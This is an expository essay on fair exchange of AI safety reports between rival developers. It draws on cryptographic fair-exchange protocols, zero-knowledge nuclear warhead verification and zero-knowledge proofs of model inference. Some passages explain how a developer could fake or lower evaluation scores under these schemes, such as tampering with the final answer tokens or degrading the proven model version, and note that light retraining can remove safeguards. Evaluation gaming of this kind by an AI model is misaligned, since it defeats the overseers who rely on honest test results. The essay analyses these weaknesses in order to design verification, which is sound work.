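The two fallbacks are independent before the first message, so they agree half the time, but after the last message they always agree. The rate of agreement must therefore rise by 50 percentage points over 2r messages, so at least one message must raise it by 25/r points or more. With 100 rounds, that is a quarter of a point. Around that message, one party knows more about the result than the other and can bias the toss by quitting when the result looks unfavorable. Cleve showed that one of the parties can always achieve a bias of at least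 some fixed fraction of 1/r, so adding rounds can reduce the bias but not remove it.

Since a perfectly fair coin is impossible, so is a perfectly fair swap of secrets, even of one bit each. With such a swap, A and B could each pick a random bit, swap the bits and use their XOR as a perfectly fair coin. If either refused to swap, the other could use its own bit, which is just as random.

In 2008 Dov Gordon, Carmit Hazay, Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell showed that two parties can compute AND, OR and Yao's millionaires' problem with complete fairness, as long as the range of possible inputs is small. For two decades before that, many cryptographers had taken Cleve's result to mean that hardly any useful calculation between two parties could be completely fair.

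Their method for comparing two numbers is quite simple. Suppose A and B want to know whether A's score is higher than B's. An ordinary MPC run first prepares sealed answers for 101 rounds, one round for each possible score. The parties then open the rounds from the lowest score up, and each gets its real answer only in the round that matches its own score. Anyone who quits early counts as having entered the lowest possible score.

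If A scored 72 and B scored 78, A learns in round 72 that its score isn't higher than B's. If A then quits before B reaches its own round, B assumes that A had the lowest score and correctly concludes that A's isn't higher. If B scored 65 instead, it already got its answer in round 65, so A gains nothing by quitting. The same reasoning applies if B quits.

A and B can fairly learn whether both scores are at least 60, because that rule is an AND of two bits. Cleve's result rules out swapping the keys fairly afterwards. Neither side could work out the other's key from a fallback, and a method with one round for every possible 128-bit key would never finish in practice.

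### Making a swap fair enough

One solution is to have a third organisation help with the calculation, as in the Danish auction. Cleve's obstacle arises when half or more of the participants may cheat. With three participants, of whom at most one cheats, MPC can deliver any result fairly. The third organisation would hold only random-looking shares, so it couldn't read the reports on its own. But if it secretly worked with B, the two could read everything A had entered. Competing companies could probably agree on a university or an industry body for this role, but hostile states would find it much harder to agree on anyone.

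**Gradual release** needs no third party. A and B swap their keys one bit at a time and prove each bit is correct. If B quits, it is at most one bit ahead, so it has about half as many keys left to try as A does. This is reasonably fair if both have similar computers. But if B can test a trillion keys a second, A can test a billion, and B quits with 60 bits left, B can find the rest of A's key in at most two weeks, while A may need more than 36 years to find B's. Dan Boneh and Moni Naor reduced this problem in 2000 with timed commitments, which take a long series of steps to force open. Each step depends on the one before, so buying more computers doesn't help much.

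Gradual release suits two states that have comparable computing power and no court with authority over them. But neither can be sure how much computing power the other has, and a state that hides its best computers has an advantage.

An easier option for companies is to use an arbiter who acts only in disputes. Cryptographers developed protocols of this kind in the late 1990s. A encrypts its key so that only the arbiter can decrypt it, and sends the encrypted key to B with a zero-knowledge proof that it is the right one. B then sends its own key to A, and A replies with its unencrypted key. If A doesn't reply, B gives the arbiter A's encrypted key and a copy of its own key. The arbiter decrypts A's key for B and passes B's key to A. The arbiter needs B's key because otherwise B could skip the exchange and get A's report without giving up its own.

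The arbiter never needs to see the reports, since only A and B have the encrypted files. If both developers follow the protocol, it doesn't learn that an exchange took place. It still has to be available and honest when something goes wrong. A law firm or a safety institute could serve as arbiter for two companies, and a court could punish it for favouring one of them. Two states would need a neutral government or an international body, and either state might suspect the arbiter of giving in to pressure.

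Financial penalties can also discourage quitting. In a design that Lindell published in 2008, if one party quits after getting the answer, the other is left with a digitally signed cheque that a court can enforce. In later designs, each developer puts down a deposit in Bitcoin and gets it back only by publishing its key before a deadline. Publishing the key is safe as long as nobody else has the encrypted file.

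The deposit, D, has to satisfy

D > V(alone) − V(both),

where V(alone) is what a developer gains if it gets the other's report and gives nothing in return, and V(both) is what it gains if they swap. If cheating is worth $30 million more than swapping, a deposit of $10 million won't prevent it. Companies can at least estimate these numbers and add a contractual penalty. A government that expects a military advantage from the report may not care about any deposit it could realistically be asked to make.

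### Parties who look after themselves

The protocols described so far divide participants into honest parties and cheats. *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* (Halpern and Teague, 2004) instead assumes that everyone is selfish. Each party most wants to learn the secret and, after that, wants as few others as possible to learn it, which describes competitors fairly well.

Under these assumptions, an exchange with a known last round fails because no party has a reason to share in that round, so none has a reason to share in the round before it, and so on back to the first. The same would happen to developers who take turns opening their logs. Halpern and Teague found that all the protocols they could locate for exchanging secrets had a known last round, including several kinds of gradual release.

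Their solution is to make it unpredictable which attempt will be the last. Suppose three parties each hold a share of a secret and need all three shares to read it. In each attempt, every party privately tosses a coin that comes up heads with probability α. Together they compute whether the number of heads is odd, without revealing the individual coins. A party sends its share only if the number is odd and its own coin is heads. When the number is odd, either all three parties send their shares and everyone learns the secret, or only one does and nobody learns it. If a party fails to send when it should, the others stop for good.

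A party that is supposed to send doesn't know which of the two cases it is in. If it keeps its share back, it learns the secret alone with probability

α² / (α² + (1 − α)²),

and otherwise the others catch it and nobody learns anything. Suppose that learning the secret alone is worth 10, learning it together is worth 4, and not learning it is worth 0. With α = 0.5, cheating is worth 5 on average, so a selfish party cheats. With α = 0.4, cheating is worth only about 3.1, so it does better to send. The price is time, because the protocol takes 5/α³ rounds on average, or about 78 in this case.

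In 2006, Gordon and Katz published such a method for a secret split between two parties, which Halpern and Teague had concluded was impossible. In each round, a dealer gives the two parties shares of either the real secret or an obvious fake, and they can't tell which until they combine the shares. If one party withholds its share, the round is probably fake, and the other party then stops cooperating. With the same values as before, each party does better by sharing honestly if fewer than 40% of the rounds are real. The parties can use MPC in place of the dealer.

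These methods could appeal to states because they rely on self-interest rather than a judge. But both sides must send their messages at the same moment, and whoever sets the probabilities must have some idea of how much each side would gain by cheating, which governments try hard to conceal. A state could allow for this uncertainty by making real rounds very rare, though this would lengthen the exchange.

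The incentive to cheat also depends on what the report contains. If A has found a jailbreak that works on both companies' models, it may want B to know, because an accident at B could hurt A too. The assumption that each side wants to keep the other ignorant fits elicitation methods much better. Developers could send each other the warning first, without special protection, and use the fair-exchange protocol only for the elicitation methods.

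## Inspecting a warhead without learning its design

Secure multiparty computation can keep a developer's score secret, but it can't verify that the score is true. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. A country that agrees to dismantle 100 warheads could hand over 100 fakes and hide the real ones. Inspectors could detect the fakes by measuring each object closely, but no country allows this, because an adversary who learned the design could adjust its defences, and others could copy it.

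American and Russian negotiators have mostly avoided the problem. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) explains that past agreements concentrated on dismantling missiles and bombers, which are much easier to check than warheads. That approach doesn't work for warheads in storage.

### Why neither side trusts the machine

The traditional solution is an information barrier, a machine that takes a detailed radiation measurement, analyses it inside a sealed box and shows only a green or red light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, describe two tests such a machine could run. An attribute test checks a few agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, so the country under inspection (the host) knows exactly what a fake has to contain.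 A template test compares the object with a warhead the inspectors already accept as genuine. The template test is harder to fool, but it needs a much more revealing measurement.

The host worries that the machine will secretly record the design, and the inspectors worry that it has a hidden switch that turns the light green for a fake warhead. Philippe, Barak and Glaser note in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* that most projects end up assuming the host will supply the machine. The inspectors then have to check it on the host's premises, perhaps with the host's tools.

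A 2014 paper by the same Princeton group, in the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control*, explains how difficult that would be. The host could alter a chip in ways that existing methods can't detect, or build in a fault that appears only at a certain temperature. The inspectors generally couldn't examine the machine after using it, because by then it would have handled classified data.

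If the inspectors supply the machine instead, even the coloured light is a risk, because a rigged machine could encode other information about the warheads in a series of passes and fails. Philippe, Barak and Glaser suggest that the host commit to the results without releasing them, keep the machine and take it apart. The host would release the results only once it was satisfied that the machine had not been rigged.

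### Marbles, neutrons and a random choice

Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed in 2012 that inspectors should never measure the secret. They published a simpler version of the idea in *Nature* in 2014, and the Princeton group uses marbles to explain it.

Suppose the host has two cups of 37 marbles each and wants to prove that the numbers are equal without revealing them. It secretly puts 63 marbles in each of two buckets. The inspector decides which cup goes into which bucket, the host pours, and the inspector counts 100 marbles in each. The inspector would have counted 100 whatever the original number was, and so learns nothing about it.

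If the second cup holds only 30 marbles, the host can prepare one bucket with 63 and another with 70, but it has to do this before the inspector chooses. Half the time the inspector will pair the cups and buckets the wrong way, and the buckets will contain 107 and 93.

With warheads, neutrons replace the marbles. A neutron beam passes through the warhead to a grid of detectors and forms an image of the warhead's interior, like an X-ray. The detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny liquid droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The bubbles remain, so the host can put some in beforehand, and nobody can tell them apart from the ones that form during the inspection.

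The inspection then goes as follows:

1. The two sides agree on N_max, the average number of bubbles a detector would collect with nothing in front of it.
2. The host privately exposes two sets of detectors to neutrons until they hold the negative of a real warhead's image. If a detector would collect N_ref bubbles behind the warhead, the host preloads it with N_max − N_ref.
3. The inspectors bring in a reference warhead that they trust and the object they want to check. They choose at random which set of detectors to use with each.
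4. The host exposes both objects to the beam while each side monitors its strength with its own instrument.
5. The inspectors count the bubbles. Each detector should hold about N_max − N_ref + N_item, where N_item is the number that formed behind the object. If the object matches the reference, every detector reads about N_max and the image is flat.

For example, suppose N_max is 1,000 and a detector would collect 600 bubbles behind a real warhead. The host preloads it with 400. A real warhead brings the total to about 1,000, while a fake that lets through more neutrons might bring it to 1,100. Random variation is typically about √1,000, or 32, so an excess of 100 would stand out.

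The random variation in the readings mustn't reveal anything either. If the host could preload exactly 400 bubbles every time, only the other 600 would vary, and inspectors who saw enough readings could work out the 600 from the size of the variation. Because the host also makes the preload with neutrons, it varies too, and the total varies as much as it would with no object there.

A host that prepares one honest preload and one to match a fake has a 50% chance of getting caught in the first round. Its chance of escaping n rounds is (1/2)ⁿ, or about 3% after five, so the inspectors would catch it about 97% of the time. Glaser and Goldston (2015), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, call this 50% confidence after one round and 95% after five. These figures are the chance of catching a host that cheats. The chance that the object is real also depends on how likely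 the host was to cheat.

Testing many objects together is faster. If the inspectors compare 25 objects with one reference, they have 26 sets of detectors to assign. A host that has included one fake and preloaded one set of detectors to match it escapes detection only if the inspectors happen to assign that set to the fake, a 1 in 26 chance.

In practice, a mismatch may also go unnoticed. If β is the chance of that, a host's best chance of escaping with n objects, including the reference, is

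1/n + (1 − 1/n)β.

For ten objects and β = 0.1, this is 19%. Further rounds would reduce it.

### The experiment with metal cubes

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes the Princeton team's test of the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, which used no warhead or nuclear material. The team arranged two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium in a pattern that stood in for the reference warhead. An inch of steel stops 44% of the neutrons they used, and an inch of aluminium stops 27%. The team hid the cubes under an aluminium hood and placed a row of seven detectors behind them.

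Each exposure took about four minutes and would have produced about 120 bubbles per detector with nothing in the way. The team added up ten exposures for each pattern, which brought N_max to 1,191. They calculated how often a matching object would give readings at least as uneven as those they saw.

| Pattern under the hood | Chance of readings this uneven from a matching object |
|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 47% |
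| Left and right swapped | less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | about 3 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |

The last fake is a borderline case, because inspectors who had agreed to reject only results with a chance below 1% would have accepted it. *Experimental Demonstration of a Physical Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, by Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, describes an earlier run with an N_max of only 154. In that run, single inspections didn't always detect this swap, and the team had to average five inspections.

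Detecting a subtler fake would require far more bubbles. In the group's simulations of a test object containing about 8 kilograms of tungsten, a 95% chance of detecting that 7% of the tungsten had been replaced with lead could require an N_max of 32,000. At the rate in the cube experiment, that would take about 18 hours of exposure per object. The team planned to use detectors up to 25 times as sensitive, which would cut this to under an hour. The team would also need a new way to count the bubbles, because they hide one another in photographs.

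The experiment used one viewing angle and one neutron energy. A real inspection would also have to distinguish weapons-grade uranium or plutonium from other grades of the same metal. The team proposed using lower-energy neutrons for this. Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton demonstrate a novel physical technique* (2016) listed several other open questions, including how to obtain and confirm a reference warhead and whether anyone could safely fire neutrons at a real one.

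### The objections from Sandia

Sandia National Laboratories, which helps design American nuclear weapons, held a tabletop exercise on the protocol on 3 September 2014. Its specialists in cryptography, radiation detection and arms control liked that inspectors made their choice at the last minute, and thought this could be useful with other kinds of detector too. They were much less convinced by the comparison with cryptography.

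The most serious objection in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) concerns the reference warhead. The protocol shows only that the objects are the same as one another, and without a trusted reference they could all be "statistically equivalent to an empty container". The reference also has to be present at every inspection, so somebody has to guard it continuously between inspections.

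Philippe and colleagues accept in their 2016 paper that the protocol needs a reference warhead, and suggest taking one from a missile that the inspectors choose. The host might have planted a fake there in advance. To catch this, the Sandia panel suggested choosing several missiles at random from a large field and checking that their warheads match. To defeat that test, the host would have to put fakes on a large share of its missiles, which would weaken the deterrent it was trying to preserve. This seems a fairly good answer for the first inspection, but the reference warhead would still need guarding afterwards.

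Warhead measurements are also hard to repeat. Computers can repeat a cryptographic test thousands of times, but the panel estimated that each warhead measurement could take tens of minutes to hours. The panel doubts that anyone could do many more than a few tens of measurements per object (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, *Zero Knowledge Protocol*). Testing objects in batches helps considerably, as the example with 26 sets of detectors shows.

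The panel also worried that accidents could reveal the design. If the host places a genuine warhead slightly off-centre, its edges show up in the image. If the neutron source fails completely, the inspectors see the entire preload, which is the secret image in negative. Errors too small to notice in one inspection could also add up over many.

Glaser and Goldston proposed a safeguard against this. The inspectors would photograph the detectors without developing the film, and the host would then check the detectors in private. If the readings were flat, the host would release the detectors, and the inspectors would develop the film to make sure nobody had changed the detectors. But a cheating host could use this step to hide a failed test, so the inspectors would have to treat repeated refusals to release the detectors as failures. The panel suggested mixing up the detectors before anyone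 counts the bubbles, so that the inspectors could see that some reading was wrong but not where, though it wasn't sure this would hide everything.

Macdonald and Kemp (2018), in *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, show why a host would find it hard to put a limit on such leaks. They divide what inspectors learn, on average, into two parts:

I(Θ; X) + D(p_true(X) ‖ p₀(X)).

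Θ is the warhead's design and X is the measurement. The first term measures how strongly the readings depend on the design, and the host can calculate it. The second measures how much the true pattern of readings differs from what the inspectors expected, which the host can only guess. The host can therefore calculate a minimum for the leak, but there is no general maximum.

The panel wanted inspectors to see the equipment reject a fake, since otherwise they couldn't be sure it was measuring anything. However, a rejection exposes part of the preload. Under the 2016 protocol, inspectors can clear the bubbles from some detectors afterwards and test them again in the open beam. This shows that the detectors work, but not that the whole system would have caught a fake.

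A zero-knowledge proof is also meant to convince only those who take part. That is usually an advantage in cryptography, but other countries would want evidence that the host and the inspectors hadn't staged the result together.

### Newer designs and no treaty

No country has adopted the method. Kowitt and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no state had yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms-control agreement with another state. The physics is still at the laboratory stage, and no treaty calls for the method.

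Peter Marleau, the lead author of the critique, went on to develop a zero-knowledge system called CONFIDANTE, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Overcoming the trust barrier in nuclear weapons verification measurements*. Sweany, Marleau and colleagues' *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (2025) reports twenty laboratory trials of an imaging system that raises an alarm when two objects differ. The team judged the alarm rates high enough to encourage countries to comply.

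Kowitt and colleagues returned to the information barrier but built it from about 500 simple electrical parts, each large enough to check individually. Only 15 of them handle the sensitive signal. The device counts neutrons in two agreed time windows, one in which uranium-235 absorbs them strongly and one in which it doesn't. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness sits in the beam so that inspectors can't work out how much of the absorption comes from the object. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for a depleted uranium fake, a difference of six standard deviations. The team hasn't tested the device on plutonium or on fakes with the right material in the wrong shape.

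A Chinese team has tried to do without the reference warhead. Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, simulated neutrons passing from a warhead through a plastic wall with a secret pattern of holes, and trained a neural network to recognise the readings from real warheads. The network also accepts loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as a warhead's. Lyu and colleagues present this as evidence that the network doesn't depend on the secret design, but it also means a country could hand over spare uranium and keep its warheads. The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025) reported that the project had completed only its first step.

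### From warheads to models

AI developers could easily copy the inspectors' late choice. Suppose developer A says it runs the same model on 26 servers, but has put a weaker version on one of them to show to developer B. If B picks the server after A has committed to what is on each, B has a 1 in 26 chance of picking the weak one. The commitment is essential because A could otherwise replace the model on all 26 servers overnight, much faster than a country could rebuild its warheads.

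Checking that two models are identical is much easier than comparing two warheads. Developers can compare hashes of the model files, with no measurement noise or physical misalignment to correct for. However, even a harmless difference between the files produces a mismatch, whereas the neutron test can allow for small differences in manufacture. To allow for harmless differences between models, developers would need to agree on how much two models can differ and still count as the same. Small differences can matter, because a little extra training can be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

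The bigger obstacle is the lack of a reference for a dangerous model. Inspectors can take a reference warhead from a missile because a country that relies on its missiles has good reason to put real warheads on them. Two AI models can both help someone make a biological weapon without resembling each other internally, so comparing one with the other proves little. Requiring both models to score at least 60 is an attribute test, with the weakness that Glaser, Barak and Goldston identified. The developer knows the threshold and can prepare a model to score above or below it, as suits the developer.

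Models are also much easier to hide than warheads. Finding secret warheads is already difficult, and Glaser and Goldston set that problem aside, but a country needs plutonium or enriched uranium to make another warhead. A developer can copy a model onto a few drives, so watching the developer delete the original proves very little.

The Princeton team avoided the problem of untrustworthy chips by recording the sensitive measurement in bubbles instead of electronics. AI inspectors don't have that option, because a model can only run on a computer. They need either a mathematical proof that the computer did the right calculation or hardware that both sides trust.

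## Proving facts about an AI model without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof would let developer B show that its model scored at least 60 on the shared bioweapons test without giving developer A the model. During 2026, the computation needed for such proofs fell enough to make them practical for short test questions, even with a large model. Proving how a developer trained a large model still takes far too much computation. No proof can cover some of the claims a rival would most like to check.

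### What a proof guarantees

A proof concerns a public statement and a secret that makes it true. Here the statement might be "the model behind this commitment scored at least 60 on these questions". The secret would be the model's weights (its parameters) plus the random number in the commitment. Yao, Barahimi and Ravi (2026), in *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents*, list three properties that a proof system needs:

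- **Completeness:** if B has a secret that makes the statement true, and both sides follow the protocol, A almost certainly accepts.
- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, A accepts with only a negligible probability, whatever B does.
- **Zero knowledge:** a program that doesn't know the secret can produce records of the exchange that look just like real ones, so a real record can't teach A anything except that the statement is true.

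The program can produce these records only because it chooses A's random challenges in advance, which B can't do in a real exchange. Anyone could likewise write down the marble counts in the warhead example, "100 and 100", without seeing a marble.

Ordinary soundness isn't quite enough for a claim about a committed model. A 256-bit hash matches a vast number of possible files, and one of them is bound to be a model that scores 60, so the claim that such a model exists is trivially true. B therefore needs a proof of knowledge, which shows that it actually holds such a model.

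### From weights to a proof

B first commits to the weights, usually with a Merkle tree. It should do this before seeing the questions, because otherwise it could train a model to get whatever score it wanted on them.

Software then turns the model's arithmetic into constraints, which are equations that hold only if every step is correct. Suppose part of a model has the secret weights 2 and 4, receives the inputs 3 and 5, and calculates (3 × 2) + (5 × 4) = 26. This gives two multiplication constraints, 3 × 2 = 6 and 5 × 4 = 20, and one addition constraint, 6 + 20 = 26. Steps that are hard to express this way, such as exponentials, become lookups in a table of permitted values.

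Next, B runs the test and records every intermediate number. In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), the record for a model with 32 billion parameters and 4,096 tokens of text contains about 117 billion numbers, including the weights. If A checked them one by one, it would do as much work as running the model and would see all the weights.

The proof avoids this by treating the numbers as points on curves. Let t = 1 stand for the first multiplication and t = 2 for the second. These three lines pass through the right values:

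L(t) = 2t + 1 (the inputs, 3 and 5)

R(t) = 2t (the weights, 2 and 4)

P(t) = 14t − 8 (the products, 6 and 20)

If both products are correct, L(t)R(t) − P(t) is zero at t = 1 and t = 2, so it must be a multiple of (t − 1)(t − 2). In this case,

L(t)R(t) − P(t) = 4(t − 1)(t − 2).

B commits to the three lines and the factor 4. A then picks a random t, such as 10. B reveals that L(10) = 21, R(10) = 20 and P(10) = 132, and proves that these values match its commitments. A checks that 21 × 20 − 132 = 288, which equals 4 × 9 × 8.

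If B had claimed that the second product was 21, P(10) would be 141, and the left side would be 279 instead of 288. If a product is false, the two sides can be equal for at most two values of t, whatever factor B picks. Solberg's system uses the same idea with more complicated curves. It draws its challenges from about 2¹²⁴ values, so a few random checks can cover billions of multiplications.

A still learns something about the weights from the value R(10) = 20. To hide them, B can add random multiples of (t − 1)(t − 2) to the lines before committing, which changes their values everywhere except at t = 1 and t = 2. Sable does not include this protection. Solberg estimates that a developer who used Sable with a secret model would leak the weights after about 20,000 proofs.

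B can also derive t from a hash of its commitments instead of waiting for A to choose it. The proof then becomes a file that anyone can check later without B's help.

All this arithmetic is modulo a prime number. If the prime were 101, then 26 and 127 would count as the same number, and B could pass off one as the other. To prevent this, Sable adds limits that keep every quantity in a constraint too small to wrap around. Its prime is about 2.1 billion, which makes its calculations fast.

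### What proofs cost

Early systems were slow even with tiny models. *ZKTorch* (2025) took 599 seconds to prove a run of GPT-2, which has about 0.1 billion parameters, while an older system, ZKML, took 3,601 seconds on the same hardware. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang published zkLLM, which uses graphics processors and can handle models with 13 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports the computational overhead of its method for a model with 7 billion parameters.

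Two systems from November 2026, Sable and FlashProve, are much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which hides the weights.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds | 0.18 MB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 141 MB | 19 seconds | No |
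| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024 tokens | about 9 seconds | 18.8 MB | 17 seconds | Yes |

Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that committing to the model with FlashProve took 39 minutes, and that the commitment can be used for roughly 16 million requests. The proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load. The only earlier proof of the same model needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

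Solberg compares the systems by dividing proving time by the number of tokens and the number of parameters in use. By this measure, FlashProve is about 54 times faster than zkLLM, though part of the gain comes from newer processors. The systems also prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the next token after a stretch of text, while Sable checks every token of a reply and the rule for when to stop.

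These speeds are probably realistic. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reran a published test on a small model and reached 89% of the reported speed. A hidden mistake in the software is a more serious concern, since it might let B forge a proof. Anthropic's team used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the protocol is sound, but Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Rivals have one advantage here over rivals who share a chip, because each can write its own checking program. A Chinese ministry, for example, wouldn't have to trust an American program.

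Spot checks take less computation than full proofs. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a random selection of a model's layers and includes one run with a 70-billion-parameter model. Sampling works well against a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, because the substitution affects every layer, but it works badly against small changes. If a proof covered 8 of 80 layers, it would miss a change to one layer nine times out of ten.

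Song (2026) proposes a different kind of spot check in *FlashProve-Next*. By default, it tolerates errors in just under half of the computation and just under half of the tokens in a reply. A developer could therefore fake a test score by changing only the last few tokens, where the model gives its answer. Song explicitly says that the system is not meant to catch this kind of tampering.

### A thousand-question test

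Suppose B's model has to answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each fitting into 1,024 tokens, with a single letter per answer. The proofs would cover about a million tokens. At FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens a second, they would take 2.6 hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI. The commitment would take another 39 minutes, so the test would cost about $10 if an H100 rents for $3 an hour.

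The 1,000 proofs would fill 18.8 GB. One processor core takes about 21 seconds to check a proof, so 24 cores working separately could check them all in 15 minutes. If B's model used ten times as many parameters per token as Maverick, and costs rose in proportion, the price would still be only about $100.

Longer answers are harder to prove. If B had to prove each token of a 1,000-token answer separately, the same test would take about 2,600 GPU hours and cost nearly $8,000. FlashProve has an optional mode that checks a whole stored reply, but against a looser rule. Sable could prove 1,000 exchanges of 4,096 tokens each for $64, but it would not hide the weights. Neither system has been shown to handle a test in which an AI agent works on a task for hours, since FlashProve's proofs cover 1,024 tokens and the longest that Solberg reports covers 16,384.

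B would also reveal more than it wanted to, because FlashProve hides the weights but not the replies. A would see all 1,000 answers and could work out B's exact score. To reveal only that the score was at least 60, B would need one more proof, showing that it holds 1,000 valid proofs and that at least 600 of the answers match the answer key. Solberg has built only part of a system for proving that other proofs are valid. If the answers were essays, the developers would also have to agree on a model to mark them, and B would have to prove the marking too.

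The model in the proof isn't exactly the one B's customers use, either. AI models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the result can depend on the order in which a processor adds them. FlashProve and Sable avoid this by basing their proofs on a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. FlashProve's version chose a different next token than the original did 6.8% of the time on one set of text and 9.4% of the time on another. Test scores seem to change less. Solberg found that the whole-number versions of two models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard tests.

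A difference of that size matters only to a developer whose score is close to the threshold. But B could also deliberately damage the whole-number version to get a low score. To rule this out, B would have to prove that it converted the original weights by an agreed procedure.

Another problem with whole-number versions, according to Song, is that an honest developer can't prove what its real model produced if the two versions disagree about a reply. A rival who sees which proofs fail can also gradually learn about the model's hidden calculations. Song's system instead checks that the original decimal calculations stay within agreed rounding limits. It took 450 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

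### Claims that fit into a calculation

A proof can cover any claim that B can write as a calculation on data it has committed to, which includes some but not all claims about safety.

| Claim | What B has to prove | Practical now? |
|---|---|---|
| This report is the one B sealed in March | A hash matches | Yes, at almost no cost |
| B's committed model scored at least 60 on these questions | One model run per question, and the marking | Yes for short questions, if A may see the answers |
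| A committed filter approved this reply | One run of the filter | Yes for a small filter |
| This training run used fewer than 10²⁶ operations | Every step of the training run | Not for large models |
| The testers tried hard enough | No agreed calculation exists | No |
| B has no stronger model | The committed data can't settle this | No |

A proof that a filter ran covers only the replies for which B produces one. Doing this for every reply from a busy service would multiply its computing costs many times over. B could instead commit to a log of its replies and let A choose at random which ones B must prove were filtered. If the log is complete and 1% of the replies bypassed the filter, a random sample of 100 would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them.

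High scores are easier to support with proofs than low ones. If a model answers fresh questions correctly, it has at least some of the knowledge the test measures. A low score may mean that B prompted the model poorly or trained it to fail. The developers can agree on exact prompts, a number of attempts and an amount of extra training, and B can in principle prove that it followed this procedure, but deciding whether the procedure was good enough requires outside judgement.

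Even a genuine high score may come from somebody else's model. Anyone can download Llama 4 Maverick, so B could commit to it, prove its score and obtain A's report. A FlashProve proof doesn't show who trained the model or whether B uses it for anything.

The amount of computing in a training run is easy to calculate, because training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. But to show that its parameter and token counts are true, B would have to prove that the training run happened as claimed, and such proofs are far less developed than proofs that a model produced a given answer.

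In 2024 Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues published ZKAudit, a system in which a developer commits to its training data and weights, then proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can then ask questions about the data, such as whether it includes a certain copyrighted image. ZKAudit worked for image classifiers and simple recommendation systems. Kaizen, another 2024 system, took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters.

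*zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends the estimates to language models with up to 13 billion parameters. It times each type of operation separately on made-up data, then adds up the times for a batch containing one 512-token text. A real training run repeats such steps on trillions of tokens. If proving a $100 million training run cost 72 times as much as the run itself, the same ratio as for FlashProve's answers, the proof would cost $7.2 billion.

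### Rules that hold in every case

A test covers only the questions in it, whereas model checking, an established method in chip design, can prove that a system obeys a rule in every possible situation. The "model" here is a description of the system's possible states and the steps between them, not an AI model. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) shows how to produce such a proof while keeping the system secret.

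Suppose B's monitoring software pauses an AI agent when the agent makes a dangerous request, sends up to three reminders to a human supervisor, and shuts the agent down if nobody answers. B wants to prove that the agent can't stay paused forever. B gives each waiting state a number, which starts at 3 and falls by one with each reminder. If every step spent waiting lowers the number, and no step raises it, the wait must end, because a whole number can't keep falling without going below zero.

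B publishes the rule and the numbers but keeps the steps secret. In the simpler of two methods, B commits to its list of steps and proves that none of them would break the pattern. A system with n states has n² possible steps, and in two hours the prototype could handle at most about 4,096 states, or nearly 17 million possible steps. The other method works only for software that B can describe with simple linear rules, but it handled about 2 million states in the same time.

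Berrang and colleagues tested their prototype on ordinary software, including a protocol for opening network connections. A language model has far too many possible states for either method, so the approach suits the software around the model, such as access controls and shutdown procedures. B would also need to show that the system it committed to is the one it runs.

The published numbers can also reveal information. In the example, A can work out that B's software sends at most three reminders. Berrang and colleagues warn that in an extreme case the rule and the numbers could reveal the whole system, and they leave the user to choose a safe rule and safe numbers.

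### How a proof releases the other side's report

If B sends A a proof that B's model scored at least 60, A learns this before proving anything about its own model. To avoid this, each developer can seal its score in a commitment and prove that the sealed number is what its committed model scored on the agreed test. The proof doesn't reveal the score.

If both proofs are valid, the developers start the joint computation that swaps the keys to their encrypted reports. They use the version that checks each score against its commitment, so a developer that enters a different score from the one it committed to gets nothing.

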